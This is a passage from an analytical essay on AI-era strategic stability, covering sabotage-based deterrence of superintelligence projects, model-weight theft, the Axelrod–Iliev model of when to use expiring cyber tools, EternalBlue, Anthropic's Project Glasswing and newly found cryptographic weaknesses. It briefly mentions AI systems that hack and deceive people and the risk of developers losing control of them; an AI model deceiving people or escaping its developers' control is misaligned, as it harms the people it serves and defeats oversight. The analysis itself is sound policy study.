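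The sabotage in this scheme is preventive, as Hendrycks and colleagues call it. A state sabotages a rival's project because the project would make the rival too strong later, even though the rival is not about to attack. Later accounts use the term less consistently. TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI* calls the sabotage "preemptive", and Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, write that MAIM "represents AI preemption", comparing it to American action against Iran's nuclear programme. That action was aimed at a weapon Iran might build, so the comparison supports the word "preventive".

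Hendrycks and Khoja argue for treating such a project as an imminent threat. They say a bid for total dominance could count as an act of war, so sabotaging it would be self-defence. A government might reasonably see it that way, but only the capability is imminent, and what the owner would do with it is still a guess. Whether the threat is called imminent also matters in law. Mueller, in the Perry World House and RAND collection, points out that preemptive war may be lawful and preventive war usually isn't.

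### Are data centres more like cities or missiles?

A threat of preventive sabotage could still pressure the state that receives it to strike preemptively. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) describes a government that believes its rival will attack if the government looks close to superintelligence. The government also believes it will lose everything in that attack, so it concludes that it must attack first.

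Whether striking first makes sense depends on what the strike would destroy. Hitting the rival's data centres does nothing to its missile crews, and perhaps not much to its hackers, so it doesn't protect your own data centres. A reader who defended MAIM made this point in a comment on Wildeford and Delaney's *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*. In the model, D and S are nearly the same, because you lose your AI project whether or not you strike first, and the threshold is close to 1. On this view, data centres resemble Cold War cities, which were valuable and exposed but could not be used to retaliate. Both sides were careful because both had exposed cities.

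The comparison between data centres and cities has a serious weakness, though. Destroying Chicago would not have made the Soviet Union safer from American missiles, so the threat to Chicago made sense only as a reply to an attack. Destroying a data centre benefits the attacker by slowing a rival's rise, and under MAIM data centres are the first targets. Mazarr writes in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that MAIM "inverts the true logic of Cold War MAD". MAIM relies on both sides threatening a first strike, whereas the nuclear peace relied on neither side being able to launch a successful one.

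Hendrycks and Khoja accept much of this. They say the parallel with nuclear weapons was meant to help explain the idea, MAIM doesn't depend on retaliation, and it only has to hold off dangerous projects for some years, until states can reach an agreement they can verify. They also think the race to superintelligence would tempt states into sabotage with or without MAIM, so MAIM should be compared with unplanned attacks rather than with a calm world. This is a fair reply to critics who complain that MAIM isn't MAD, but in making it Hendrycks and Khoja give up the best reason for expecting MAIM to be as stable as MAD was.

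Attacking data centres can also weaken the victim's ability to retaliate, as attacking its missiles would, if the models running in them carry out cyberattacks, defend military networks or help to aim weapons. D and S then move apart, and the threshold falls. AI has started to do some of this work, at least in defence, as the Firefox developers' use of Anthropic's model shows. The same data centre can serve office workers in the morning and a cyber command in the afternoon, and a satellite photograph won't show which it is serving. Hendrycks and colleagues hope that inspections could separate dangerous projects from ordinary services, but this would be difficult when they differ only in their software.

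As targets, most data centres are probably still more like cities than weapons, since armed forces could fight on without them. If so, the pressure to strike first from AI projects alone is weak today. It will grow as armies come to depend on models, and faster if they run them in a few large, unprotected places. Existing weapons still matter more. Fearon, in the Perry World House and RAND collection, thinks that even if AI improved the odds of a nuclear first strike, leaders would be unlikely to plan one in cold blood. He thinks the more likely danger would be mutual fear in an intense crisis or at the start of a war.

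Hendrycks and colleagues also advise building large data centres far from cities, as the superpowers did with their missile silos. This would save lives in an attack but also make an attack easier to order. Mueller mentions the reverse tactic, in which a state puts likely targets near civilians so that an enemy will expect any attack to escalate.

In the model, hardening makes both sides more patient, and Mazarr recommends dispersing and hardening AI facilities for much the same reason. But a buried data centre takes years to build, and during that time rivals can see that they are losing their chance to stop the project. Hendrycks and Khoja would take it as confirmation of hostile intentions if a rival kept hardening despite warnings and offers to negotiate. Hardening could therefore give a rival a preventive motive during construction but reduce the pressure to strike first once the work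 is finished. A government would do better to start early, before the site holds anything worth attacking.

### What a state would have to see

Nuclear attacks are hard to miss, and nobody disputes that a missile launch crosses a red line. Wildeford and Delaney doubt that AI development has a red line this clear or this easy to detect. AI progresses in small steps, so a state that would never accept the combined result may find no single step worth a war. A rival might hide its project underground or spread the training over many sites, and even when everyone can see a project, they may not be able to tell how dangerous its models are.

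AI Frontiers adds that states watch chips and data centres because these are easy to count, while better algorithms and designs can matter as much. In January 2025, DeepSeek surprised American officials and developers with its R1 model, which had cost far less to build than leading American ones. American analysts might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service and mistake this for a rush to build superintelligence, or they might miss a new design. Schelling's seagull problem is worse here because AI progress is harder to detect than an air or missile attack. Rehman and colleagues feared that such errors would lead to "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

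Hendrycks and Khoja reply that there is at least one usable red line, which they call an intelligence recursion: large numbers of AI systems developing the next generation with no people involved. Critics worry that this could lead to superintelligence within days or weeks, too fast for a rival to respond, but Hendrycks and Khoja say most projections put it at months to years. If it took that long, a government could check its evidence, which matters most for avoiding a war by mistake. But companies hand research over to AI a piece at a time, and it would be hard to tell from outside in which month people were no longer involved.

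They also argue that a line need not be exact. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, without saying how destructive, and no one has taken down the American power grid. This is a good argument about deterring acts that everyone would notice, such as an attack on the grid. It helps less with AI research, where a rival may cross the line without any outsider knowing, or may seem to have crossed it when it hasn't.

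Poor security currently makes it easier for rivals to monitor a leading AI project. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* (ASI is artificial superintelligence) judges that American projects probably can't stop China from following their technical progress. It also notes that many influential people in China doubt that today's kind of model will lead to superintelligence, so China might see all of that progress and not be alarmed. If a leader protected its weights well enough to keep out Chinese spies, China would also lose whatever reassurance the spies had been providing.

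Wildeford and Delaney raise a different objection: a state may not dare to carry out the threat. The American nuclear posture review of 2018 allowed for a nuclear reply to some cyberattacks, so China would take a terrible risk by sabotaging an American project. An attack might also fail, or the victim might rebuild. Rehman and colleagues doubt that the threat would deter anyway, because a state that gives up its project loses about as much as one whose project is sabotaged. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that threats could still push a determined rival towards less dangerous methods and force it to spend money on protection. The doubts about carrying out the threat are reassuring about first strikes, because F is lower and the threshold is higher if sabotage is likely to fail or to bring heavy retaliation.

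### From theft to sabotage

Copying weights disables nothing, so theft by itself affects only P and leaves F, D and S unchanged. It can therefore make a crisis worse only through the leader's fear of the future. (A laggard that expects to get the weights may find peace more attractive.) Theft would endanger the leader's forces only if it led to something else.

An intruder who can copy a model's weights may also be able to damage them. Hendrycks and colleagues put stolen weights on the same rung of their ladder as spoiled training runs and failing chips. They say a single unknown flaw in an iPhone, or in the messaging program Slack, would be enough to spy on most companies' AI projects, and that insiders could tamper with weights or training data. The link between theft and sabotage is plausible, but they give no case of a thief who took a model and then damaged it.

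An intruder who can steal an AI model's weights probably still has more to do before they can sabotage the project. Someone who has reached the computers that hold the weights has got past most of what protects them. But copying the weights requires only permission to read a file, while corrupting them requires permission to change it, and an owner with a clean backup can restore the original. The cooling and power systems may be on a separate network. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's nuclear facilities, proved that software can secretly break machinery, but it isn't evidence of how often data thieves become saboteurs. A thief also has a reason not to sabotage the project. Mueller suggests that China might choose to follow closely behind the United States and use the results of American research, in which case it would prioritize spying, and sabotage would cut off its supply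 of research.

A leader that finds an intruder in its systems can't tell which of these motives is behind the break-in. AI Frontiers points out that there is only a fine line between spying to see how far a rival has got and stealing its work. In a crisis, the leader would also have to consider that the intruder might be preparing to shut the project down. Faulty training runs would add to the confusion. Hendrycks and colleagues observe that training is so unpredictable that a saboteur could pass off the damage as bad luck, and for the same reason a nervous government could mistake an ordinary failure for sabotage.

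Theft could therefore both raise the leader's estimate of the chance of attack and lower the threshold at which it strikes first. Suppose the leader puts the chance of attack at 15%, and finding an intruder raises that to 25%. If its threshold is one third, it still waits. If it also expects to lose the weights, and its threshold has fallen to one fifth, it strikes. This scenario is hypothetical and follows from Schelling's account of warning. It also requires a leader that treats an ordinary intrusion as a sign of war, which governments used to being hacked may be slow to do.

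The other possibility is that the laggard uses the stolen model against the leader. A model that is good at finding software flaws could look for them in the leader's networks. If the leader also used the model to guard those networks, the thief could practise against its own copy without the leader noticing. A surprise attack would then do more harm, so S would be lower and the leader would have more reason to strike first. Models already find large numbers of software flaws, but Hendrycks and colleagues report no case of a stolen model being used to attack its original owner. They do give a reason to worry about power supplies and other infrastructure, which is that their software may go unrepaired for years, while programs such as the Chrome browser are repaired often.

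But the leader has had the same model for longer, so it can look for the flaws first. Fearon adds that if both sides can get into each other's military networks, neither can be sure that its own complicated operations will work, which could make starting a war a little less attractive. The leader would be in most danger if it didn't know about the theft, or knew but hadn't finished fixing the flaws.

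## The case that a temporary capability will be used before it expires

A leader that expects a rival to copy its model could use the remaining months to repair its own software or to break into other people's. Either way it would be using an exploitation window, because the capability may be less useful to its owner once someone else has it. Spy agencies have long had this problem with secret ways into foreign computers, and a simple theory addresses how long the owner of such a tool should wait before using it.

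### When to use a tool that may stop working

Axelrod and Iliev (2014), in *Timing of cyber conflict*, considered a government that has found a way into a rival's computers. If it uses this access, the rival may notice and close the gap. If it waits, the rival may find and repair the flaw anyway. The government knows what it could gain by acting today and how often high-stakes occasions tend to arise, but not when the next one will come.

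Two probabilities describe the tool. (The letters have nothing to do with the S and P of the first-strike calculation.)

- Stealth, S, is the chance that the tool will still work next year if the government uses it now.
- Persistence, P, is the chance that it will still work next year if the government leaves it alone.

Let s be the stakes, meaning what the government would gain by using the tool this year. Let w be the discount factor, which was d in Fearon's model, and let V be the value of owning a working tool at the start of a year, before that year's stakes are known. Using the tool now brings in the stakes plus whatever chance remains of using it again:

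s + wSV

Keeping it brings in nothing this year but leaves a better chance of having it next year:

wPV

The government should therefore use the tool when the stakes are higher than the threshold T:

T = w(P−S)V

Axelrod and Iliev don't write out this formula, but it follows from their equation for V and agrees with their results. They calculate the tool's value for each possible threshold and pick the best one. In their main example, a die roll sets each year's stakes, w is 0.9 and S is half of P. If the tool is certain to last while unused, P is 1, V is 7.69 and T is 0.9 × 0.5 × 7.69, or about 3.5. The government should then use it on a roll of 4 or more, which is the threshold Axelrod and Iliev found. If P is only 0.1, V is 3.66 and T is below 0.2, so the government should use the tool on any roll.

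The effect of persistence is easiest to see when one use always destroys the tool (S = 0) and the stakes are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. V is then (1+T²)/2, because the government collects the stakes in years when they are above T and holds something worth T in the other years. Combining this with T = wPV gives:

T = (1 − √(1 − w²P²)) / (wP)

With w at 0.9, T is about 0.56 for a tool with a persistence of 0.95, so its owner would use it in 44% of years. For a tool with a persistence of 0.5, T is about 0.24, and the owner would use it in 76% of years. A tool that is likely to expire is therefore used sooner and for lower stakes.

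High stealth also makes early use more attractive, though for a different reason. The owner loses little by using the tool, so an intelligence agency that uses a well-hidden tool every day may be under no time pressure.

The best time to use the tool also depends on how much the stakes vary. If they are always about the same, as Axelrod and Iliev think they are for credit-card thieves, the owner gains nothing by waiting and should use the tool at once. If a few occasions matter far more than the rest, the owner should be more patient. Suppose the six faces of the die were worth 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32. With S = 0, the owner of a tool with a persistence of 0.95 should wait for a 16 or a 32, while an owner with a persistence of 0.5 should use it on an 8 or higher. For a government, war with a major rival would be one of the rare high-stakes occasions, so it might hold a good tool unused for years,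 even one that was slowly becoming obsolete.

Axelrod and Iliev applied the model to four cases. Stuxnet relied on four unknown software flaws, and fixing even one of them could have disabled it, so its persistence was probably low. But it was hidden well enough to avoid detection for 17 months, and the stakes were high because Iran did not yet have enough enriched uranium for a weapon. The model implies that the attackers should have used it as soon as they could, and apparently they did. In 2010, China halted rare-earth exports during a dispute with Japan over a detained trawler captain. China had 97% of the world's exports, and its customers had willingly let their own production close. After the halt, Japan and the United States invested in other suppliers. Axelrod and Iliev think China should have saved this power for something more important.

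These cases illustrate the model more than they test it. Axelrod and Iliev had to estimate stealth and persistence after the event, and they suggest that either low persistence or high stealth could explain China's routine cyber espionage. With that much freedom, most decisions could be made to fit the model. The rare-earths case also shows that a government can have good reasons to wait and still not wait.

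### What copying spoils

Expected theft lowers persistence only if the theft would stop the capability from working for its owner. Suppose a capability has a persistence of 0.95 without theft, the chance of theft within the year is q, and a theft makes the capability useless to its owner with probability k. Its persistence is then 0.95 × (1−qk). The thresholds below again apply when one use destroys the capability and stakes run from 0 to 1.

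| How often a theft makes the capability useless to its owner | Threshold if theft has an even chance | Threshold if theft is certain |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| One time in five | 0.47 | 0.40 |
| Half the time | 0.36 | 0.22 |
| Always | 0.22 | 0 |

If a capability works just as well after a rival copies it, even certain theft gives the owner no reason to use it sooner. Most of what a general AI model can do is like this, because the leader's own copy still works after the theft. The rival's gain may give the leader a preventive motive, but the leader gains nothing by, for example, designing a new drug before the theft instead of after it.

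A secret flaw that gives access to a rival's computers is near the bottom of the table. If the rival is the thief, it can repair the flaw the same day. If the thief is someone else, it may use the flaw carelessly, sell it or publish it, and the rival will probably hear of it. Methods of breaking codes are similar, although changing a cipher across a whole country takes much longer than installing a patch. An expired method also keeps some value, because a code-breaker can use it to read messages recorded before the cipher changed. Surprise belongs here too, since a new kind of drone attack that works because nobody has prepared for it loses much of its worth when the plans leak.

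If a model that is good at finding software flaws is stolen, the leader keeps that skill but may no longer be the only one who knows about the flaws its model has already found, because the thief's copy can search the same programs. In 2014 Axelrod and Iliev cited evidence that other people independently rediscovered only 3–5% of the flaws in the Chrome and Firefox browsers over three years, so someone who found a flaw could expect it to stay secret for a long time. But that figure came from different people searching in different ways. Two copies of one model would probably find many of the same flaws, so the leader would have reason to use or repair all the flaws it had found before the thief started searching.

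A secret can also be lost when someone else discovers it independently. *AI and International Security*, an OpenAI paper by Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026), distinguishes social secrets, such as what ministers said in a meeting, from technological secrets, which are facts about the physical world or mathematics that others can discover without stealing anything. British intelligence, for example, invented public-key cryptography, the basis of secure internet traffic, and kept it secret for years until outsiders worked it out. The paper asks whether AI will shorten the time that technological secrets last. If it does, Axelrod and Iliev's model implies that everyone's threshold for using them will fall. They reasoned that the more effort people put into finding flaws, the sooner the owner of a flaw will use it, because others are more likely to find it too. A leader in AI could therefore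 feel pressure to use its cyber tools quickly even if its model weights were safe from theft.

### Attack, defence and time

A leader can use the months before a capability expires in at least three ways. It can attack, for example by reading a rival's messages or disabling the rival's radar. It can defend, by finding and repairing its own weaknesses before anyone else can exploit them. Or it can slow down to make its AI safer or to negotiate while it has something to offer. A company has few lawful ways to attack, but it can do the other two.

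The prospect of theft speeds up attacks that depend on secrecy. It also makes defence more urgent, because a thief with a copy of the model can look for the same weaknesses as the leader. But it makes the lead less useful for gaining time, since a leader that pauses its work benefits little if a rival copies the model halfway through the pause.

The best-known argument for using a lead as time comes from Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, in the 2024 essay series Situational Awareness. Aschenbrenner expected AI to start automating AI research and then to improve very quickly. At a critical moment, developers might need to stop for six months to be sure they could control their systems, or to devote much of their compute to safety research. A country with a healthy lead could "cash in" part of it to do so. A six-month delay would leave a country with a two-year lead 18 months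 ahead, but would put one with a two-month lead four months behind. Aschenbrenner thought that with a two-month lead, the United States would almost certainly keep racing.

Aschenbrenner also wanted to use the lead for diplomacy. He thought a treaty between equal rivals was fanciful because, if a few months' lead could be decisive, either side could gain too much by secretly breaking the treaty. But once the United States was clearly going to win, he thought it could offer China the peaceful benefits of superintelligence and a promise not to interfere in its affairs if China accepted safety rules and limits on the spread of dangerous systems. His precedent was the nuclear non-proliferation regime, in which states that gave up the bomb received help with civilian nuclear power.

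Both plans depend on the lead lasting. China would accept such a deal only if it believed it could not catch up, and a government that expected to have the American weights by next year would do better to stall. Aschenbrenner saw this, and feared that without much tighter security China could steal the weights and begin its own rapid improvement, perhaps with less caution. He therefore argues mainly for protecting the lead so that the United States has one to use. The essays also warn that those behind would have a strong preventive motive to strike AI data centres first, because they would have only a limited time before the leader pulled away for good.

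Two years later, the lead Aschenbrenner hoped for had not appeared, but Anthropic argued in its paper on 2028 that people may look back on 2026 as "the breakaway opportunity for American AI". It wants a longer lead for much the same purposes as he did. In its hopeful scenario, China cannot match the American models of 2028 until 2029 or 2030, and democracies use that time to write the rules for advanced AI. They also use their models to close the security gaps that let Chinese hackers into their networks. Anthropic thinks talks on AI safety with Chinese experts would go best while the United States is well ahead.

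Anthropic supports the defensive case with Claude Mythos Preview, a model that can find software flaws by itself and combine them into working attacks. Anthropic argues that if a Chinese company had built such a model first, the Chinese government could have used it to get further into American infrastructure. The worry is reasonable, though Anthropic would profit from the controls it recommends. The example also shows why a window for defence is valuable, since whoever has the model first can decide whether to tell the software's owners or its attackers about the flaws.

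How much anyone can do in a few months is harder to judge. Anthropic says a government could field a new military AI capability within weeks. The officials whom Pruet and colleagues interviewed worried more about whether their organisations could absorb the technology. Richard Danzig, a former US navy secretary, compared their situation to a feast laid before someone whose jaw is wired shut. Pruet and colleagues suggest measuring how long a country's compute takes to become available after the government decides to use it for a national purpose. If that takes longer than the lead is expected to last, the government has no window to exploit, however good the model is.

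### The tools the NSA lost

The clearest case of an owner that learned of a theft involves the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications for the United States and also protects American government networks. In August 2016 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began to publish NSA hacking tools. It had not yet released EternalBlue, which could take over computers running Microsoft Windows. The *Washington Post* later reported that the NSA had used EternalBlue for more than five years and warned Microsoft after learning of the theft. Microsoft issued a patch on 14 March 2017, and the Shadow Brokers published the tool on 14 April.

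On 12 May attackers used it to spread WannaCry, a program that locked people's files and demanded a ransom. WannaCry hit more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries, including many in British hospitals. Machines with Microsoft's patch were protected against this method of attack. The American and British governments blamed North Korea.

The theory of a closing window predicts that once the NSA knew of the theft, it would have used the tool on almost any target, because the tool's persistence had collapsed. It may have done so for a while, but it also gave the tool up by warning the software's maker. Axelrod and Iliev's formula leaves out the reason, which is that the thief could use the tool against the owner's own side. American companies, hospitals and government offices also ran Windows. If L is the harm the thief would do to the owner's side, then using the tool is worth s − L,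 because it doesn't stop the thief. Warning the software's maker prevents most of the harm, so it is worth roughly 0. The owner should therefore give the warning whenever L is greater than s, and L was very large for a flaw in an operating system as widely used as Windows.

L would be small for a flaw that existed only in a rival's equipment, such as its military radar or a telephone exchange that nobody else buys. An owner that expected to lose a tool based on such a flaw would have no one at home to protect by reporting it, so the pressure to use the tool before it expired would be strongest. An agency can also use a tool heavily for a few weeks and then report the flaw. The public record cannot show whether the NSA did this in the months before March 2017.

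WannaCry also shows how slowly a window can close. Two months after the patch came out, hundreds of thousands of computers still lacked it. Axelrod and Iliev cite an earlier study that found about 30% of published flaws remained unpatched a month later. A thief can therefore still do a lot of harm with a stolen tool after the original owner has given it up, and a leader that plans to defend itself has to start well before the expected theft.

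### Mythos and Project Glasswing

Anthropic faced a similar choice in 2026, though no known theft had forced it. Its model Mythos Preview could find large numbers of software flaws, and rivals would probably build or obtain something similar before long. On 7 April the company launched Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations the model to search their own software, instead of putting it on general sale. The project began with about 50 partners, and Anthropic widened access in June (Davison, 2026, *Anthropic widens Project Glasswing reach*). Anthropic also searched open-source programs that much of the internet relies on and reported flaws to their maintainers.

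Finding flaws has been much faster than fixing them. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Garrity (2026) reviewed, for the security firm VulnCheck, Anthropic's public ledger of its open-source results as of early September. Anthropic had 26,153 findings by then. It had reported 2,096 to maintainers, and the ledger marked 202 as fixed. By November, according to VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), findings had grown by nearly 12,000 to 37,966, and fixes had grown by 15 to 217.

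Most of those findings were only candidates, so comparing them with the number of fixes makes the project look worse than it was. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) put the number of candidates at over 29,000 in October, of which staff had been able to check about 6,000 by hand. The September figures for flaws reported to maintainers are a better guide, with roughly ten reported for each one fixed. Some reports are also wrong or unimportant. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports from Anthropic's newer scanning service.

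The open-source count also leaves out what may be the most useful part of the project. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, points out that it excludes the flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco find and quietly repair in their own products. Firefox, whose developers repaired many bugs with the model's help, has paid engineers, while many open-source programs depend on a few volunteers. Using the window for defense seems to have worked best where the software's owner had the staff to act on what the model found.

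So an expected deadline can make defenders start earlier, but it doesn't give them more people to do the work. In October, Anthropic named human checking as the bottleneck, and Todd reported in *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part* that experts said much the same about repairs. This creates some danger, because a defender that finds flaws faster than anyone can repair them builds up a list of working ways into other people's systems. A thief who got into its network might find that list more immediately useful than the weights.

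Little of that harm is visible so far. VulnCheck traced 442 publicly catalogued flaws to Anthropic by November and knew of only two that attackers had used. But these counts include only published flaws and detected attacks, so they are weak evidence of what a careful intelligence agency with a comparable model might be doing.

### The cryptographic weaknesses of December 2026

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had told the American government first and consulted it closely on what to publish and when. They did not name the affected systems or describe their methods, and they said there was no immediate threat to the public. The weaknesses do not affect the post-quantum standards, newer codes based on different mathematics that governments had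 already chosen to protect against future quantum computers. Both companies had planned to move their own systems to these standards over several years, but now intend to finish in the first half of 2027, and earlier for critical systems.

The companies gave a reason that matches the defensive case for a window: finding weaknesses early "gives defenders time to act". They added that American laboratories are not the only ones doing research. Two companies found weaknesses separately and within months of each other, without any known theft, which suggests that a secret of this kind may not last long in anyone's hands. (They did not say whether they had found the same ones.)

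As with Windows in 2017, the finders' main consideration was probably the danger to their own side. They, their customers and their government use the same codes as everyone else, so L was again very large. The repair is much slower this time. Pruet and colleagues note that NIST, the American standards agency, began its search for quantum-resistant codes in 2015, long before anyone had a quantum computer able to break the old ones, partly because organisations would need many years to change over.

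On 2 December the NSA had asked the operators of the most sensitive American networks to speed up their own switch to quantum-resistant encryption. Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, reported that officials saw no immediate threat but that researchers expected the attacks to improve. Tsai (2026), in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*, quotes the agency's warning that adversaries are "already collecting encrypted information" to read once they can. Changing codes protects only later messages, so anyone who learns to exploit the old codes' weaknesses will still be able to read whatever an adversary has already recorded. That is a reason to hurry even when no attack is under way.

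Announcing the weaknesses may also prompt anyone else who has found them to use them sooner. Until December, an agency that could exploit one of them might have expected it to last for years and saved it for important messages. Now the agency knows that its targets are changing their codes. In Axelrod and Iliev's terms, the weakness's persistence has dropped, so the agency should use it on lesser targets while it can. People who had not found any weakness have also learned that one exists. The companies presumably weighed this against leaving everyone exposed, and withholding the methods should limit the damage. Still, a defender's warning can increase the number of attacks even as it shortens the time available for them.

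The American government may also have a window. It learned of the weaknesses before the public did, and the NSA reads foreign communications as well as protecting American ones. Until other countries change their codes, the government could try to use what the companies told it. Nothing published shows that it has, but an agency doing so would have good reason to hide it, whereas the companies and the NSA had to speak publicly to get other people to switch. The public record therefore likely contains most of the large defensive uses of such a window and very few of the offensive ones.

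## The case that expected theft makes war less likely

A government has more reason to start a war over AI if it fears being left behind for good than if it expects to catch up. If Chinese leaders thought that an American company was about to build a superintelligence that only Americans would have, they might consider attacking its data centres, but they could wait instead if they expected their spies to bring home a copy. Several writers have made versions of this point, mostly in passing.

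Wildeford and Delaney doubt that superintelligence would put one country far enough ahead to dominate the rest, partly because "ASI could be stolen". In 2025 they thought China could very likely steal an American model if it wanted to, and so stay competitive even if its own AI industry fell behind.

A defender of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), the sabotage-based form of deterrence, replied beneath their essay that this was compatible with the scheme. The commenter wrote that a state is endangered by the gap between its AI and its rival's, so neither side has much incentive to attack while both are confident that the gap will stay small. On this reasoning, stealing weights is arguably "a type of maiming attack", because it narrows the gap as sabotage would. But theft does so by improving the laggard's AI rather than by setting back the leader's, which matters to a state that fears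 the technology itself. Hendrycks and colleagues expected rivals to attack a project partly because its owner might lose control of it, and a copy of the model in another country does not reduce that fear.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) set out the argument in more detail in *Against racing to AGI*. They imagine AI climbing through a series of capability levels, and doubt that any single step would give its owner a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough to overpower every rival. A state at level 30 might dominate rivals at level 15 but not rivals just behind it. Getting 15 levels ahead is hard if rivals can copy each model. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum judged that no AI company could yet stop a determined state from doing so. They add that the thief must be good at using and improving what it steals, and that AI might eventually help developers keep thieves out.

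Rendall and colleagues also report this view. They cite *Against racing to AGI*, which two of them wrote, and an interview that Helen Toner of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) gave to the *New York Times* in August 2026. CSET's *The A.I.s Are Already Out of Control* (2026) says the interview covered AI systems that hack and deceive people and whether companies can control them, so espionage was probably a side issue.

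The idea that expected theft makes war less likely combines three claims, any of which could be true without the others. Expected theft may make the laggard less afraid of a lasting shift in power. It may show each side what the other has, so that neither races against an imaginary lead. It may also give both sides less reason to race for a lead.

### A smaller gap to fear

Fearon's model, used earlier for a leader that feared theft, also applies to a laggard that fears being left behind. Suppose again that the leader would have a 70% chance of winning a war today. This time, if nobody steals the weights, the leader's advantage grows and its chance rises to 95% in a year. If the laggard steals them, the leader's chance falls to 50%. If q is the chance of theft within the year, the laggard's average chance of winning a war next year is 5% + 45% × q.

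At a discount factor of 0.9, the laggard's 30% chance today is worth 3 years of the whole prize. If it waits, the most it can get is a year of full concessions, followed by whatever its new odds are worth. Waiting is better than even a costless war when:

1 + 0.9 × (0.5 + 4.5q) > 3

This is true when q is above about 38%. The leader's 70% chance is worth 7 years of the prize, so it prefers to wait when:

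1 + 0.9 × (9.5 − 4.5q) > 7

This is true when q is below about 63%.

| Chance of theft within the year | Laggard's average chance of winning next year (30% today) | Who would gain by fighting now if war cost nothing |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | The laggard |
| 25% | 16% | The laggard |
| 50% | 28% | Neither |
| 75% | 39% | The leader |
| Certain | 50% | The leader |

Up to a point, expected theft weakens and then removes the laggard's motive for preventive war, as the calming view predicts. Beyond that point, the leader has the motive instead, because it now expects to decline. The high cost of a real war widens the range in which neither side wants to fight, while a lack of concessions narrows it. If war were costless and each side conceded only what today's odds already justified, the range would shrink to a single point, at about 56%.

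The calming view works best if theft would merely keep the two sides where they are. If the stolen model left the laggard's chance at 30%, even certain theft would give the leader no reason to attack in this model, because its position would be no worse than today's. (A government that had come to think of its future dominance as already its own might still see the theft as a loss.)

The table also assumes the two sides agree about the chance of theft. In practice the laggard knows what its spies have stolen and the leader can only guess. If the spies have secretly copied the model, the laggard can relax and the leader doesn't know it has anything to fear. The worst case is when the spies have failed but the leader believes they succeeded. The laggard then thinks it is about to be left behind, the leader thinks it is about to lose its advantage, and both have a motive to fight.

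Even a secret theft could do harm later, in a crisis. Rendall and colleagues point out that a state might enter a confrontation without knowing that hackers had got into its systems, and that two sides might go to war each thinking its chances were good. A laggard that had secretly copied the leader's AI couldn't reveal this without exposing its spies, so the leader might press demands in the false belief that it still had a monopoly.

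Delay is another problem for the calming view, because a lead of a few months is a larger gap when AI progress is faster. Hendrycks and Khoja, like the commenter who defended MAIM, are concerned with a period when AI systems build their own successors. During such a period, a laggard that got each model six months late might have as much to fear as one that got nothing.

### Seeing what the rival has

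A spy who copies a model can also find out how good it is. Suppose two countries have equally capable AI, but each thinks there is a 30% chance that the other is far ahead. If falling far behind would be a disaster, each may speed up to be safe, then take the other's speeding up as a bad sign. If both could run each other's best models, they would know that they were level. On this view, better security could speed up a race by keeping rivals from learning that they are level.

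The parallel with nuclear weapons is only partial. A stolen model can help a country build the next one, whereas counting a rival's missiles doesn't give it any of them. A country with several thousand warheads also gains little from another, so two such countries that can count each other's warheads can both safely stop building more. But a country that has stolen a strong model and leaves it idle has to worry that the original owner is using the same model to pull ahead.

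The spies also learn only about the model they copied, not about a stronger one they didn't find or how many chips the rival has to run its models. Unless both sides steal, only one of them learns anything. If the copied model turned out to be much better than expected, and the laggard lacked the chips to make much use of it, the theft could cause the alarm it was supposed to prevent.

Each side could instead give the other online access to its best model without handing over the weights. But neither could be sure that it was using the rival's best model, or that the rival hadn't weakened the model for outside users.

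*The Manhattan Trap*, by Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman, considers how rivals might learn enough about each other without stealing. It draws on research by Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare because monitoring thorough enough to prove compliance often reveals enough to endanger the state that allows it. Weight theft is an extreme case, because the thief learns what a rival has by taking it. Katzke and Futerman think that a superintelligence project would be unusually easy to monitor safely, because it would need data centres large enough for existing satellites to see. Whistleblowers, outside auditors and controls built into chips could supply more evidence. They concede that monitoring would become harder if developers learned to spread training over many sites or to use far fewer chips.

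### A lead not worth racing for

If rivals can copy every new model within weeks, a developer has no advantage that keeps them out of the market, and spending billions to be first looks less attractive.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use points to illustrate the choice between racing and holding back, though they warn against putting much weight on the exact numbers. They start with the values that supporters of racing would assign, which make racing the better choice whatever the rival does. They lower the value of a two-sided race because hurried development is dangerous. They then lower the value of racing alone because theft, sabotage and gradual progress all make it less likely that the winner could dominate anyone. The last column of the table is an illustration added here.

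| Outcome for one state | Supporters of racing | After counting the dangers of a race | After doubting that the winner could dominate | If a state that falls behind can also steal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither state races | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| It races alone | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Only its rival races | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Both race | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum conclude from the fourth column that racing is no longer the dominant strategy, but it is still the safer one on those numbers. A state that races loses nothing if its rival holds back, and gets a payoff of 1 instead of 0 if the rival races too, so any doubt that the rival will hold back is a reason to race. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum look to deterrence and international agreements to remove that doubt.

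But their case may be stronger than it looks from these numbers. If theft makes winning less valuable, it should also make losing less bad, because the loser can steal the winner's model. Raising the loser's value from 0 to 2, as in the last column, makes holding back at least as good as racing, whatever the rival does.

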